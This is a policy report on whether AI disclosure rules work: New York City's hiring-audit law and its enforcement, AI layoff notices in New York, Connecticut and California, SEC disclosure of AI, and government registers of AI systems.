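There is little evidence so far, because most of the duties have not started. New York City's hiring law is an earlier test, having required notices to job applicants since 2023. Official reporting under the newer laws may not provide the missing evidence. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the state has brought and how many firms it has given time to fix a violation. The law does not require a count of people who received a notice, asked for more information or got a decision changed. California's yearly filings include the number of risk assessments but not the number of requests from applicants.

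CK's case shows what can happen when somebody does use the right to an explanation. She complained to the data protection authority, which took her side, and in October 2019 she won a ruling that became final. Dun & Bradstreet gave her no further information, and the Vienna city authorities responsible for enforcing the ruling decided the company had already done enough. She went to court again. When the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the 2019 ruling, the Vienna court still had to decide what the company must tell her.

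Her case may be unusually slow, and the Court's ruling should make later ones easier. It also shows that counting notices would miss false explanations. CK received an explanation, but the Vienna court saw clear signs that it was false. She had reason to doubt it only because the company had supposedly rated her credit as very good, yet had led a phone operator to refuse her a €10 contract. If the false explanation had matched the refusal, she would probably have believed it.

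## Did New York City's hiring law reveal where employers use AI?

In July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 became the first law to make employers publish independent bias audits of their hiring software. Researchers have since searched for the audits and checked their contents, and New York State has examined how the city enforces the law.

### What the law requires

An employer can use an "automated employment decision tool" on job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must first post a summary of the results in the employment section of its website, along with the date it started using the tool. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

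The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that one general notice on the employer's website is enough, even if it mentions no particular job. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the law doesn't require employers to provide one.

The main statistic in an audit is the impact ratio. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it as the rate at which a tool selects members of one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. Auditors must calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, but not for age or disability.

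Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied, although that ratio might cause trouble under other anti-discrimination laws.

For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss large differences among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit would report a ratio of 1.0, meaning the two groups did equally well. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the rate of men.

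Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. The law counts each day of use as a separate violation (*NYC Local Law 144*, ETO AGORA), so an employer that used one unaudited tool every day could owe almost $550,000 a year.

### When the law covers a tool

The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. DCWP's rule limits this to employers that do at least one of the following:

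- rely only on the tool's output, such as a score or ranking;
- give the output more weight than any other criterion;
- use the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement.

New York City's law requires an audit if an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in its hiring decisions, and an interview and work experience 30% each. If the employer weights all three equally, it doesn't need an audit, even though the software and many of the decisions would be the same. Colorado's new law would probably cover the employer in both cases. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that it isn't clear how anyone would find out if a manager in practice pays most attention to the score.

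In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) trace the narrow definition to lobbying. They read the 46 comments that companies, campaigners and others sent the city about the final version of the rule. Civil society groups often wanted to remove the "substantially assist" condition because they expected employers to use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep it, and the city did. The researchers also interviewed 16 auditors and other experts, some of whom had followed the drafting and described efforts by vendors and large employers to weaken the definition. The researchers conclude that most companies came to consider their tools exempt.

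### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure compliance. The researchers recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for disclosures as a determined job seeker might. In October and November 2023, a few months after the law came into force, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

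Eighteen of the employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. Only 11 had posted both in a form that complied with the law as the researchers understood it. The results were similar for the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, of which 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about employers such as warehouses or restaurants. It could also include employers that the researchers already knew from an earlier search for audits, which probably made the rate higher than in a random sample of similar companies. On the other hand, the students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent directly to applicants.

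The disclosures were also hard to find. Some were in website footers, and others were in FAQs or among privacy notices and diversity statements. Students often ran out of time after clicking through more than 15 pages. Several apparent notices stated that the company did not use such tools. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

### Why a missing audit proves little

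Wright and colleagues introduced the term "null compliance" for their main difficulty, which was interpreting a missing audit or notice. They list seven possible reasons why either might be missing, and only some involve breaking the law.

| Why outsiders might find nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use a tool of this kind | No |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
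| It sends notices by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit |
| It posted the disclosure where few people would look | Possibly, because the audit summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |
| It hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce legal risk | Yes, if it uses the tool |

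For this reason, the 18 audits don't establish a compliance rate. If the law covered 60% of the 391 employers, or about 235, about 8% of them complied. If it covered 10%, or about 39, the rate was 46%. If it covered 5%, nearly all of them complied.

No reliable figures exist on how many employers use such tools. Even a complete survey of software purchases wouldn't show how many employers the law covers, because coverage also depends on how much weight managers give to the output. The number of posted audits is uncertain evidence too, since a cautious employer may post one that the law doesn't require.

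Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which suggests that many had concluded they were exempt. This is weak evidence about whether they were right, because an employer that had ignored the law would have good reason to give the same answer. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. Its website would look the same as that of a company hiding its use of AI.

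Wright and colleagues would solve much of this problem by having the law cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An inspector could then tell whether a tool is covered from an invoice or a demonstration of the software, without having to work out how a manager used the result. Some employers would have to audit tools whose scores they barely look at, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for knowing who has to comply.

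### What the posted audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations, including some vendors that had posted audits of their own tools. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, had an audit. An industry report found that more than 98% of these companies used software to manage applications, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies broke it.

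Some employers probably withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, although auditors had told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that threshold. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer's lawyers may advise against posting because a low ratio could help a regulator or a rejected applicant build a case, which could cost the employer far more than the city's fines.

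Gerchick and colleagues found less favorable results in their larger collection, where 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are closer than they look because a full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations. If nine in every 386 ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one. Since more than half of the published audits include a figure that could embarrass the employer, employers can't all be withholding unfavorable audits.

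Missing data makes the published ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and also assessed 20 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would fall from 40% to 33%, and the impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 20 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would rise to 1.0.

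Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for audits that gave the number of applicants with unknown demographics. They found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the extreme case where everyone with missing data belongs to the same group. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the known applicants. Auditors can also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

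Other audits may contain little or no data from the employer that posted them. Employers that use the same tool can pool their data, and an employer can rely on the pooled audit even if it contributed only a small part of the data. Several employers' audits of tools from the vendor HireVue contained identical results. When there isn't enough real data, auditors can use test data instead. One audit used randomly generated scores, which are unlikely to show bias even if the tool is biased.

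The interviews by Groves and colleagues help explain these problems. The law places duties on employers, but vendors often hold the data and may refuse to share it, sometimes citing confidentiality agreements. One auditor said that DCWP's guidance was so loose that a dishonest auditor could pick the rows of data that "would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed an even split between men and women, although the city forbids auditors to use inferred data.

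Most audits also don't show when an employer started using a tool or which jobs it uses the tool for. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use in 86% of them, although the law requires employers to publish it. In 62%, they couldn't tell which jobs the tool was for, but the law doesn't require employers to disclose that. A reader might learn that a bank uses software to score applicants, but not whether those applicants are cashiers or lawyers.

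Employers often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have skipped the yearly audit, or they may have stopped using the tool, in which case they can take down their results six months after last using it.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish it in a central collection and keep the old versions. They also want a standard format that includes the tool's version and the period the data covers. These changes would save researchers hundreds of hours and make it harder to remove an unfavourable audit unnoticed. They wouldn't reveal employers that have decided the law doesn't apply to them, because those employers would have no audits to send.

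### How the city looked for violations

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints. It asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, but an applicant whose employer never gave notice is unlikely to know either. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, adds that one caller was advised to complain to the employer instead. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits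 and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Some companies may have had more than one. The staff also found that DCWP had not used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

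All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so DCWP's review could find bad audits but not missing ones. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller found that the agency had this power and rarely used it.

In its reply, DCWP said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence isn't reassuring, because most of the test complaints had been misdirected and the agency had reviewed only employers that had already published something. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits, and more interviews and demonstrations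 of the tools.

According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP would not study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations that didn't rely on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it said it might look into some of them. The largest gap therefore remains, because better reviews of published audits won't reach employers that publish nothing.

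Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025, and the Comptroller described such actions as rare. DCWP has since become more active overall. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given it more money, staff and technical expertise, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine set out an AI strategy in autumn 2026 that emphasised enforcing existing laws.

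WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their hiring tools, which suggests the firm takes the prospect of enforcement seriously. Levine can also subpoena a company's software purchase records and its instructions to recruiters. Outsiders can't obtain these documents, which could establish whether an employer with no posted audit needs one.

### What the public learned anyway

The law did produce figures that outsiders could not otherwise have seen. Before the law, the federal agency that handles job discrimination would usually have had to pursue a complaint to learn how a tool treated different groups. Gerchick and colleagues now have an open dataset on tools from 22 vendors. All of the low ratios in it concern race, or race and sex together, so a law that required only a comparison of men and women would not have revealed them.

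Some of the benefits were inside companies. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that, for some clients, the audit produced a single document describing an AI system and led them to think about how to use AI responsibly. The same auditor said clients who saw bad results first denied them, then despaired, and finally accepted them. Some clients had believed their tools couldn't be biased because they didn't collect data on sex or ethnicity. These accounts come from people who sell audits, but the company that stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs is independent evidence that the law changed some decisions.

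Applicants gained the least from the law, because none of the reports that Wright and colleagues found explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Most were tables of numbers with little explanation. Even a clear report wouldn't let applicants compare the tool with human reviewers, because the law doesn't require employers to measure how fairly those reviewers choose. An applicant who learns that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 for people like her might prefer a human reviewer without knowing whether one would be fairer.

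## What do firms tell labour departments and investors about AI?

New York State asks employers about AI when they report mass layoffs. Since March 2025, the reporting form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff. Employers that tick it must name the technology. According to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*, 162 employers had filed more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers by the end of January 2026, and none had ticked the box.

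HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* lists Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among the employers that left the AI checkbox blank, although all three have discussed adopting AI tools. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) still reported no ticks in May, and *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) repeated the finding on December 3. Neither gives a clearly newer count of filings, so the evidence for zero ticks is stronger for the first 11 months than for the rest of 2026.

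Employers have been much more willing to mention AI elsewhere. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. From January to November 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total, as Giella reports. In the same months of 2025, they cited it for 54,694.

### Why the two counts are hard to compare

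Challenger's figures cover the whole country and include plans that may take years to carry out. In November 2026, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) mentions this plan in explaining a record month for job cuts at consumer products companies. New York would hear about such a plan only if it led to a large enough layoff in the state, and then usually only 90 days in advance. If the company shrank by not replacing people who left, it might never have to file a notice.

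Many layoffs are also too small for New York's rules. SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act* explains that an employer with at least 50 full-time staff must give notice if it lays off 250 of them, or at least 25 who make up a third or more of the workforce at one site. An employer with 600 people in an office could therefore lay off 150 from various departments without filing a notice. Challenger could still count those 150 if the employer announced the cuts.

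The periods differ too. Most of New York's 750 notices date from 2025, when AI was a less common explanation for job cuts. Blumenfeld gives a total of 1,170,821 announced cuts for January to November 2025, which means employers blamed AI for 4.7% of them. Applying that share to the 28,300 New York workers gives about 1,300.

That estimate is rough because a few large announcements account for many of the AI cuts. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on Challenger's figures by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. In a given year, most of the large announcements could easily fall outside any one state.

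If AI had contributed to layoffs at 1% of the employers that filed, and all of them answered honestly, there would be about a 20% chance that none of the 162 employers would tick the box. At 5%, the chance would be about one in 4,000. The fact that none ticked it is therefore consistent with a few AI layoffs in New York, but not with many employers having them and admitting it.

### Why nobody ticked the box

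One explanation is that AI caused few layoffs. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed businesses in New York City, the surrounding region and northern New Jersey, and found that very few had laid people off because of AI, although more were using it. According to the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, firms were more likely to retrain staff than lay them off, and some had reduced hiring. Such surveys don't name the firms that respond, so firms have less reason to hide AI layoffs in them than in public filings.

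Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who posts as random walker, argues that companies exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, and cites New York's zero as part of the evidence. On this view, employers blame AI in public because it sounds better than admitting to weak sales or hiring too many people, but are more honest with the state.

But New York's question covers all automation, not just AI. For example, an employer that lays off packers after installing a new conveyor system should tick the box. Technology probably contributed to at least some of the more than 750 layoffs, which suggests that employers leave the box blank by default, whatever the cause.

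It can be hard to tell which layoffs technology caused. Suppose a bank loses a client whose business kept 60 people busy, buys software that does the work of 60 more, and lays off 100. It can't say how many of the 100 lost their jobs because of the software. But New York asks only whether technology contributed, and here it clearly did, because losing the client explains at most 60 of the layoffs. If firms were struggling to identify causes, their answers should vary from case to case.

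Because the question is vague, employers could all answer "no" if their lawyers choose the narrowest reading. National Law Review points out that the legislature never added the question to the layoff-notice statute, so employers may doubt whether they have to answer. They may also wonder what counts as automation, or whether it must be the only cause of the layoffs. The lawyers Gutstein and Uddin (2025), however, call the box mandatory in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*. A January 2026 bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law*, would amend the statute to require employers to disclose AI's role.

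Lawyers have a reason to prefer the narrow reading, because ticking the box could embarrass the employer. The first employer to tick it would probably attract reporters and angry employees, while one that leaves it blank faces no obvious downside. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified employers' reluctance as an obstacle two months before the box appeared.

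The most likely explanation is that AI layoffs were uncommon in New York in 2025 and that employers had little reason to report the ones that happened. It becomes less convincing that such layoffs are uncommon as employers attribute more of their announced cuts to AI. If the count stays at zero through 2027 while employers elsewhere keep blaming AI for a fifth of their cuts, reluctance to report will be a much better explanation than a lack of cases.

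### What newer laws and bills would require

Since October 2026, Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 has required employers that give notice of a mass layoff to disclose whether it is connected to AI or other technological change. This requirement resembles New York's question, but it has a clear basis in statute. From 2027, the act will also require employers to tell job applicants about AI.

California will require more detail from July 2027, when SB 951 takes effect. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026. When AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer's notice must describe the job functions that the technology will take over. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), the state's employment department must also publish summaries of the notices it receives and a quarterly statewide summary of the reported displacement.

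A list of job functions is easier to check than a ticked box, because the notice also goes to the affected workers, who know what their jobs involved and may know which software now does the work. But "in substantial part" is a higher bar than New York's "contributed", and the employer decides whether that bar is met. A Californian notice that doesn't mention AI is another form of null compliance, because a reader can't tell whether AI played no part, a small part, or a large part that the employer left out.

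Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that SB 951 leaves the size thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged. Employers that fail to give the required notice face a penalty of up to $500 a day. An employer that gave notice on time but wrongly left out AI might argue that it owed no penalty.

An early, much broader version of the bill would have required 90 days' notice whenever technology displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Employers would also have had to tell the state when they stopped hiring because of AI. The requirement to report hiring stops remained through several rounds of amendments, but lawmakers removed it before passing the bill. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951* (2026) recorded an estimate that the employment department would need $1.8 million to set up the system in the May version,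 and at least $400,000 a year to run it.

If firms don't have to report hiring freezes, the state may miss the most common way AI reduces employment. For example, if 100 of an insurer's 1,000 claims handlers leave each year and the insurer gives their work to AI instead of hiring replacements, it will have 200 fewer jobs after two years without laying anyone off. The change would not appear in layoff notices in New York, Connecticut or California.

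New York's AI Labor Information Act would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many workers they had displaced because of AI, how many positions they had left unfilled, and how many jobs they had created. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), they would also report reductions and increases in working hours, their reasons for using AI, and how people oversee it. The state's labour department would publish yearly results by industry, region and size of business.

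Because this duty depends mainly on a company's size, a company would have to file even if AI hadn't affected any jobs. Officials could compare the filings with a list of employers to see who hadn't filed, but they couldn't tell from the filing alone whether a report of zero was true. Publishing only combined results would make honest answers less embarrassing, but the public wouldn't learn what any one employer had reported.

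The legislature passed the act in June 2026, by 38 votes to 22 in the Senate and 105 to 35 in the Assembly. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) quotes an opponent, Senator George Borrello, who objected to the fine of $500 a day for not reporting. He asked whether a business that used ChatGPT to make an advertisement rather than hiring someone would have to count a lost job, and suggested that the labour department run a survey instead. A survey would cost employers less and might get franker answers, but the employers most affected by AI could decline to take part.

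Governor Kathy Hochul had not acted on the bill by September 4, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). Giella does not include the bill among the state laws in her December article, which suggests that it had not become law by then.

| Law or bill | When employers report | What they report about AI | Includes jobs left unfilled? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
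| New York's layoff form | When a layoff requires state notice | Whether technology contributed, and which technology | No | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | When a layoff requires notice | Whether the layoff is connected to AI or other technological change | No | In force since October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | When a layoff requires state notice and technology is a substantial cause | Job functions that technology will take over | No | In force from July 2027 |
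| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Every year | Jobs and hours lost or gained, positions left unfilled, oversight of AI | Yes | Passed by the legislature; unsigned in early September 2026 |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Regularly | Layoffs and other effects on jobs | Yes | Before both houses of Congress |

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. According to Giella, the Department of Labor would collect figures on AI-related layoffs from private companies and federal agencies, then publish the results. A single national definition would allow comparisons between states, but employers would still have reasons to attribute layoffs to something other than AI.

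Another New York bill, the automation displacement protection act, would require employers to describe the tasks they were automating, name the vendor, and give affected workers 90 days of continued employment, equivalent pay or retraining. National Law Review reports penalties of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations. These penalties would make false reports riskier, but the cost of supporting workers would also give employers a much stronger financial reason than they have today to argue that technology was not a substantial cause.

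### When AI matters enough to tell investors

Companies whose shares trade on American exchanges also report to the SEC, and many of its disclosure rules depend on whether information is material. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In 1988 it added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both how likely the event is and how large its effect would be.

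This test can exclude changes that matter a lot to workers. Suppose a company with $10 billion in yearly profit uses AI to replace 400 employees who each cost $100,000 a year. It saves $40 million, or 0.4% of its profit, which investors might reasonably ignore. But investors would probably want to know if the same company saw a 20% chance of losing $3 billion because of a rival's AI. The company might therefore write at length about AI in its annual report without mentioning the 400 jobs.

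Companies also don't have to disclose every material fact. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the SEC's main antifraud rule to sue over pure silence. They must identify a statement that is false, or that is misleading because of what the company left out. A company that says nothing about its internal use of AI may therefore run less legal risk than one that describes it carelessly, unless another rule requires disclosure.

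AI now appears in most large companies' annual reports. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, but many of the passages were generic or gave little detail about how the company was reducing the risk.

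The growth in warnings is poor evidence of how many companies use AI. A company can warn that competitors may adopt AI faster, or that new laws may raise its costs, without using AI itself. Lawyers also have good reason to add a general warning, since it takes little effort and may help the company defend itself if the share price falls.

Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* quotes Oracle's latest annual report as stating that AI deployments "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce." Oracle is acknowledging cuts that have already happened, in a document for which it could face legal liability. It cut about 21,000 employees worldwide in a year, but the quoted sentence does not specify how many of those cuts AI caused, where they were, or what jobs the people did.

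### Claims that exaggerate AI

The SEC's best-known AI cases are about companies that claimed to use more AI than they did. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle such charges. The SEC found that Delphia had advertised investment predictions based on its clients' data but had not built the system it described.

Two later cases involved hidden human labour. Presto Automation told investors that the voice software it sold eliminated the need for people to take orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found in January 2025 that the vast majority of orders had needed human help. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with misleading investors who had put in more than $42 million. Prosecutors alleged that overseas contractors completed purchases that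 Saniger said AI handled.

These cases show that investigators who can demand a company's records can find out how much of a job software really does. In each case, AI was part of what the company was selling to customers or investors. An ordinary employer that plays down AI's role in layoffs is unlikely to face a similar case, because its shareholders may have lost nothing.

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance that would ask companies to define what they mean by AI and, where material, to report how it affects their internal operations. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, was wary of writing special disclosure rules for each new development. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that by autumn 2026 the agency's head of enforcement was looking for fraud by companies that fail to properly disclose their use of AI. That could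 include companies that understate their use, but the published cases give employers more reason to worry about exaggerating it.

### Different answers for different audiences

In early 2024, Carol Tomé, chief executive of the delivery company UPS, said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. She gave the example of salespeople who could now prepare proposals without asking pricing experts. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had not explicitly linked it to the layoffs when speaking to investors (Fortune, 2024).

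Both statements are defensible. If a salesperson no longer needs a pricing expert, the company may need fewer of them, even if no machine does an expert's whole job. Investors would conclude that costs are falling, while workers would conclude that their jobs are safe from AI.

Amazon seems to be a similar case, but the evidence against it is weaker. The NYC Comptroller's *This Report Was Not AI-Generated* quotes its chief executive, Andy Jassy, as expecting generative AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce "in the next few years". Amazon then left the box blank in New York. But a forecast about several years doesn't show what caused one layoff, and Jassy told investors in October 2025 that AI was not really driving the cuts announced that month. Amazon's filing was consistent with his explanation, though that explanation may be incomplete.

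Forecasts are also safer for companies than statements about the past. American securities law gives listed companies some protection from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements that include meaningful warnings. An executive can therefore attract investors by describing savings that AI may bring, while the form for a particular layoff covers what technology has already done.

An AI developer may tell investors about risks that it has less reason to describe elsewhere. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatically faster research, because omitting a serious risk from a share offering can create costly liability. An ordinary company with the same concern might mention restructuring costs without listing the jobs that AI had replaced.

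These incentives probably bias the public figures in opposite directions. Challenger relies on explanations that employers may choose to impress investors, so its count could be too high, although it also misses AI cuts that employers blame on something else. New York's count is probably too low. Officials could compare what an employer tells investors with what it tells the labour department and ask about any contradiction. They would need the details of each layoff, because a company could truthfully report both that AI had reduced its workforce worldwide and that its Albany office had closed for another reason.

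## Do public registers of AI systems work?

A public register lets people find out about AI systems without first knowing which organisation to ask. Most of the evidence on how well registers work comes from governments that list their own systems. China has a large register of companies' algorithms, and the EU is preparing one for high-risk AI.

### How a register works

A register needs rules on who must list a system, which facts each entry must contain, who checks the entries and what happens if one is missing. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets these rules for federal agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to list its uses of AI each year. The list must include planned, trial and recently retired uses, as well as systems that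 a contractor built or bought for the agency.

A register entry can include the problem the system is meant to solve, its outputs, start date and vendor, and any demographic variables it uses. For deployed "high-impact" uses, agencies must also describe how they test and monitor the system and any way for people to appeal. Agencies can withhold details that the law protects, but they can't withhold information to avoid embarrassment.

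An agency that uses no AI must post a notice saying so. This reduces null compliance, because an agency that posts nothing has broken the rule whether or not it uses AI. But the guidance sets no penalty for a missing entry, and it relies on agencies to identify their own AI systems.

Agencies can also report 20 common uses collectively, including writing code, drafting documents and summarising reports. An agency can therefore give the same answer whether AI writes one script a year or nearly all its code. If a frontier developer followed this rule, much of its automated AI research could appear only as a single line about generating code.

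| Register | Who must report | Recent size |
|---|---|---|
| US federal inventories | Agencies, except the Defense Department and intelligence agencies | 3,611 uses in 2025 |
| UK algorithmic transparency records | Central government departments and some associated public bodies | 125 records in spring 2026 |
| Dutch algorithm register | Government bodies, largely by choice | About 1,000 algorithms in 2025 |
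| New York City's Local Law 35 list | City agencies | 86 tools in 2025 |
| China's algorithm filings | Companies whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people | More than 300 generative AI services by early 2025, besides other algorithms |
| EU high-risk database | Providers of high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them | Main duties start in December 2027 |

### Why the federal count grew

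Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 federal uses of AI reported by 56 agencies, 105% more than the 1,757 reported for 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds a 69% increase because it uses a higher 2024 total of about 2,130.

Part of this growth came from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, the second most of any agency. It told FedScoop that its use of AI had not changed much, but that it now included research projects it had previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the federal total would have grown by about 50%. Anyone relying on the 2024 inventory would have thought that NASA hardly used AI.

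The definition of a risky use also changed. In 2024, agencies had to flag AI that could "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. In 2025, they had to flag it only if it was the "principal basis" for those outcomes. As in the hiring laws, an organisation can avoid such a test by stating that its staff also consider other factors. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used this reasoning to classify tools as not high-impact, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, labelled similar cases high-impact.

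Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that agencies had downgraded 32 of them, including machine-learning tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. Of the uses in operation that agencies did label high-impact, more than 85% lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks.

### Systems that officials didn't know they had

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) published 49 AI uses in December 2024, when its internal inventory had 107. The rules let the IRS withhold many of the others. By June 2025 the inventory had 126 active uses, of which 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, so the public would have seen fewer than half even if the IRS had complied fully.

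The internal list was also incomplete. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system that looks for possible insider threats, but did not list it until June 2025. It also left out AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, because the officials who managed the contract didn't know the service involved AI. GAO found more unlisted tools in the unit that investigates tax crimes. Some of the officials responsible for unlisted tools knew about the inventory but didn't realise it covered contractors.

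A private employer could easily make the same mistake with a recruitment service. GAO proposes searching contracts for signs of AI, which the IRS had not done systematically for its existing contracts. A search would miss some systems, because contracts often describe the result a buyer wants rather than the technology, but it would not depend on each manager recognising AI.

GAO also found flaws in 62 of the IRS entries. One entry covered a model that the agency first used to select tax returns for research audits, and that two other units later used to select people for enforcement audits. IRS officials saw this as one use because the goals were similar, although the difference matters to a taxpayer facing an audit.

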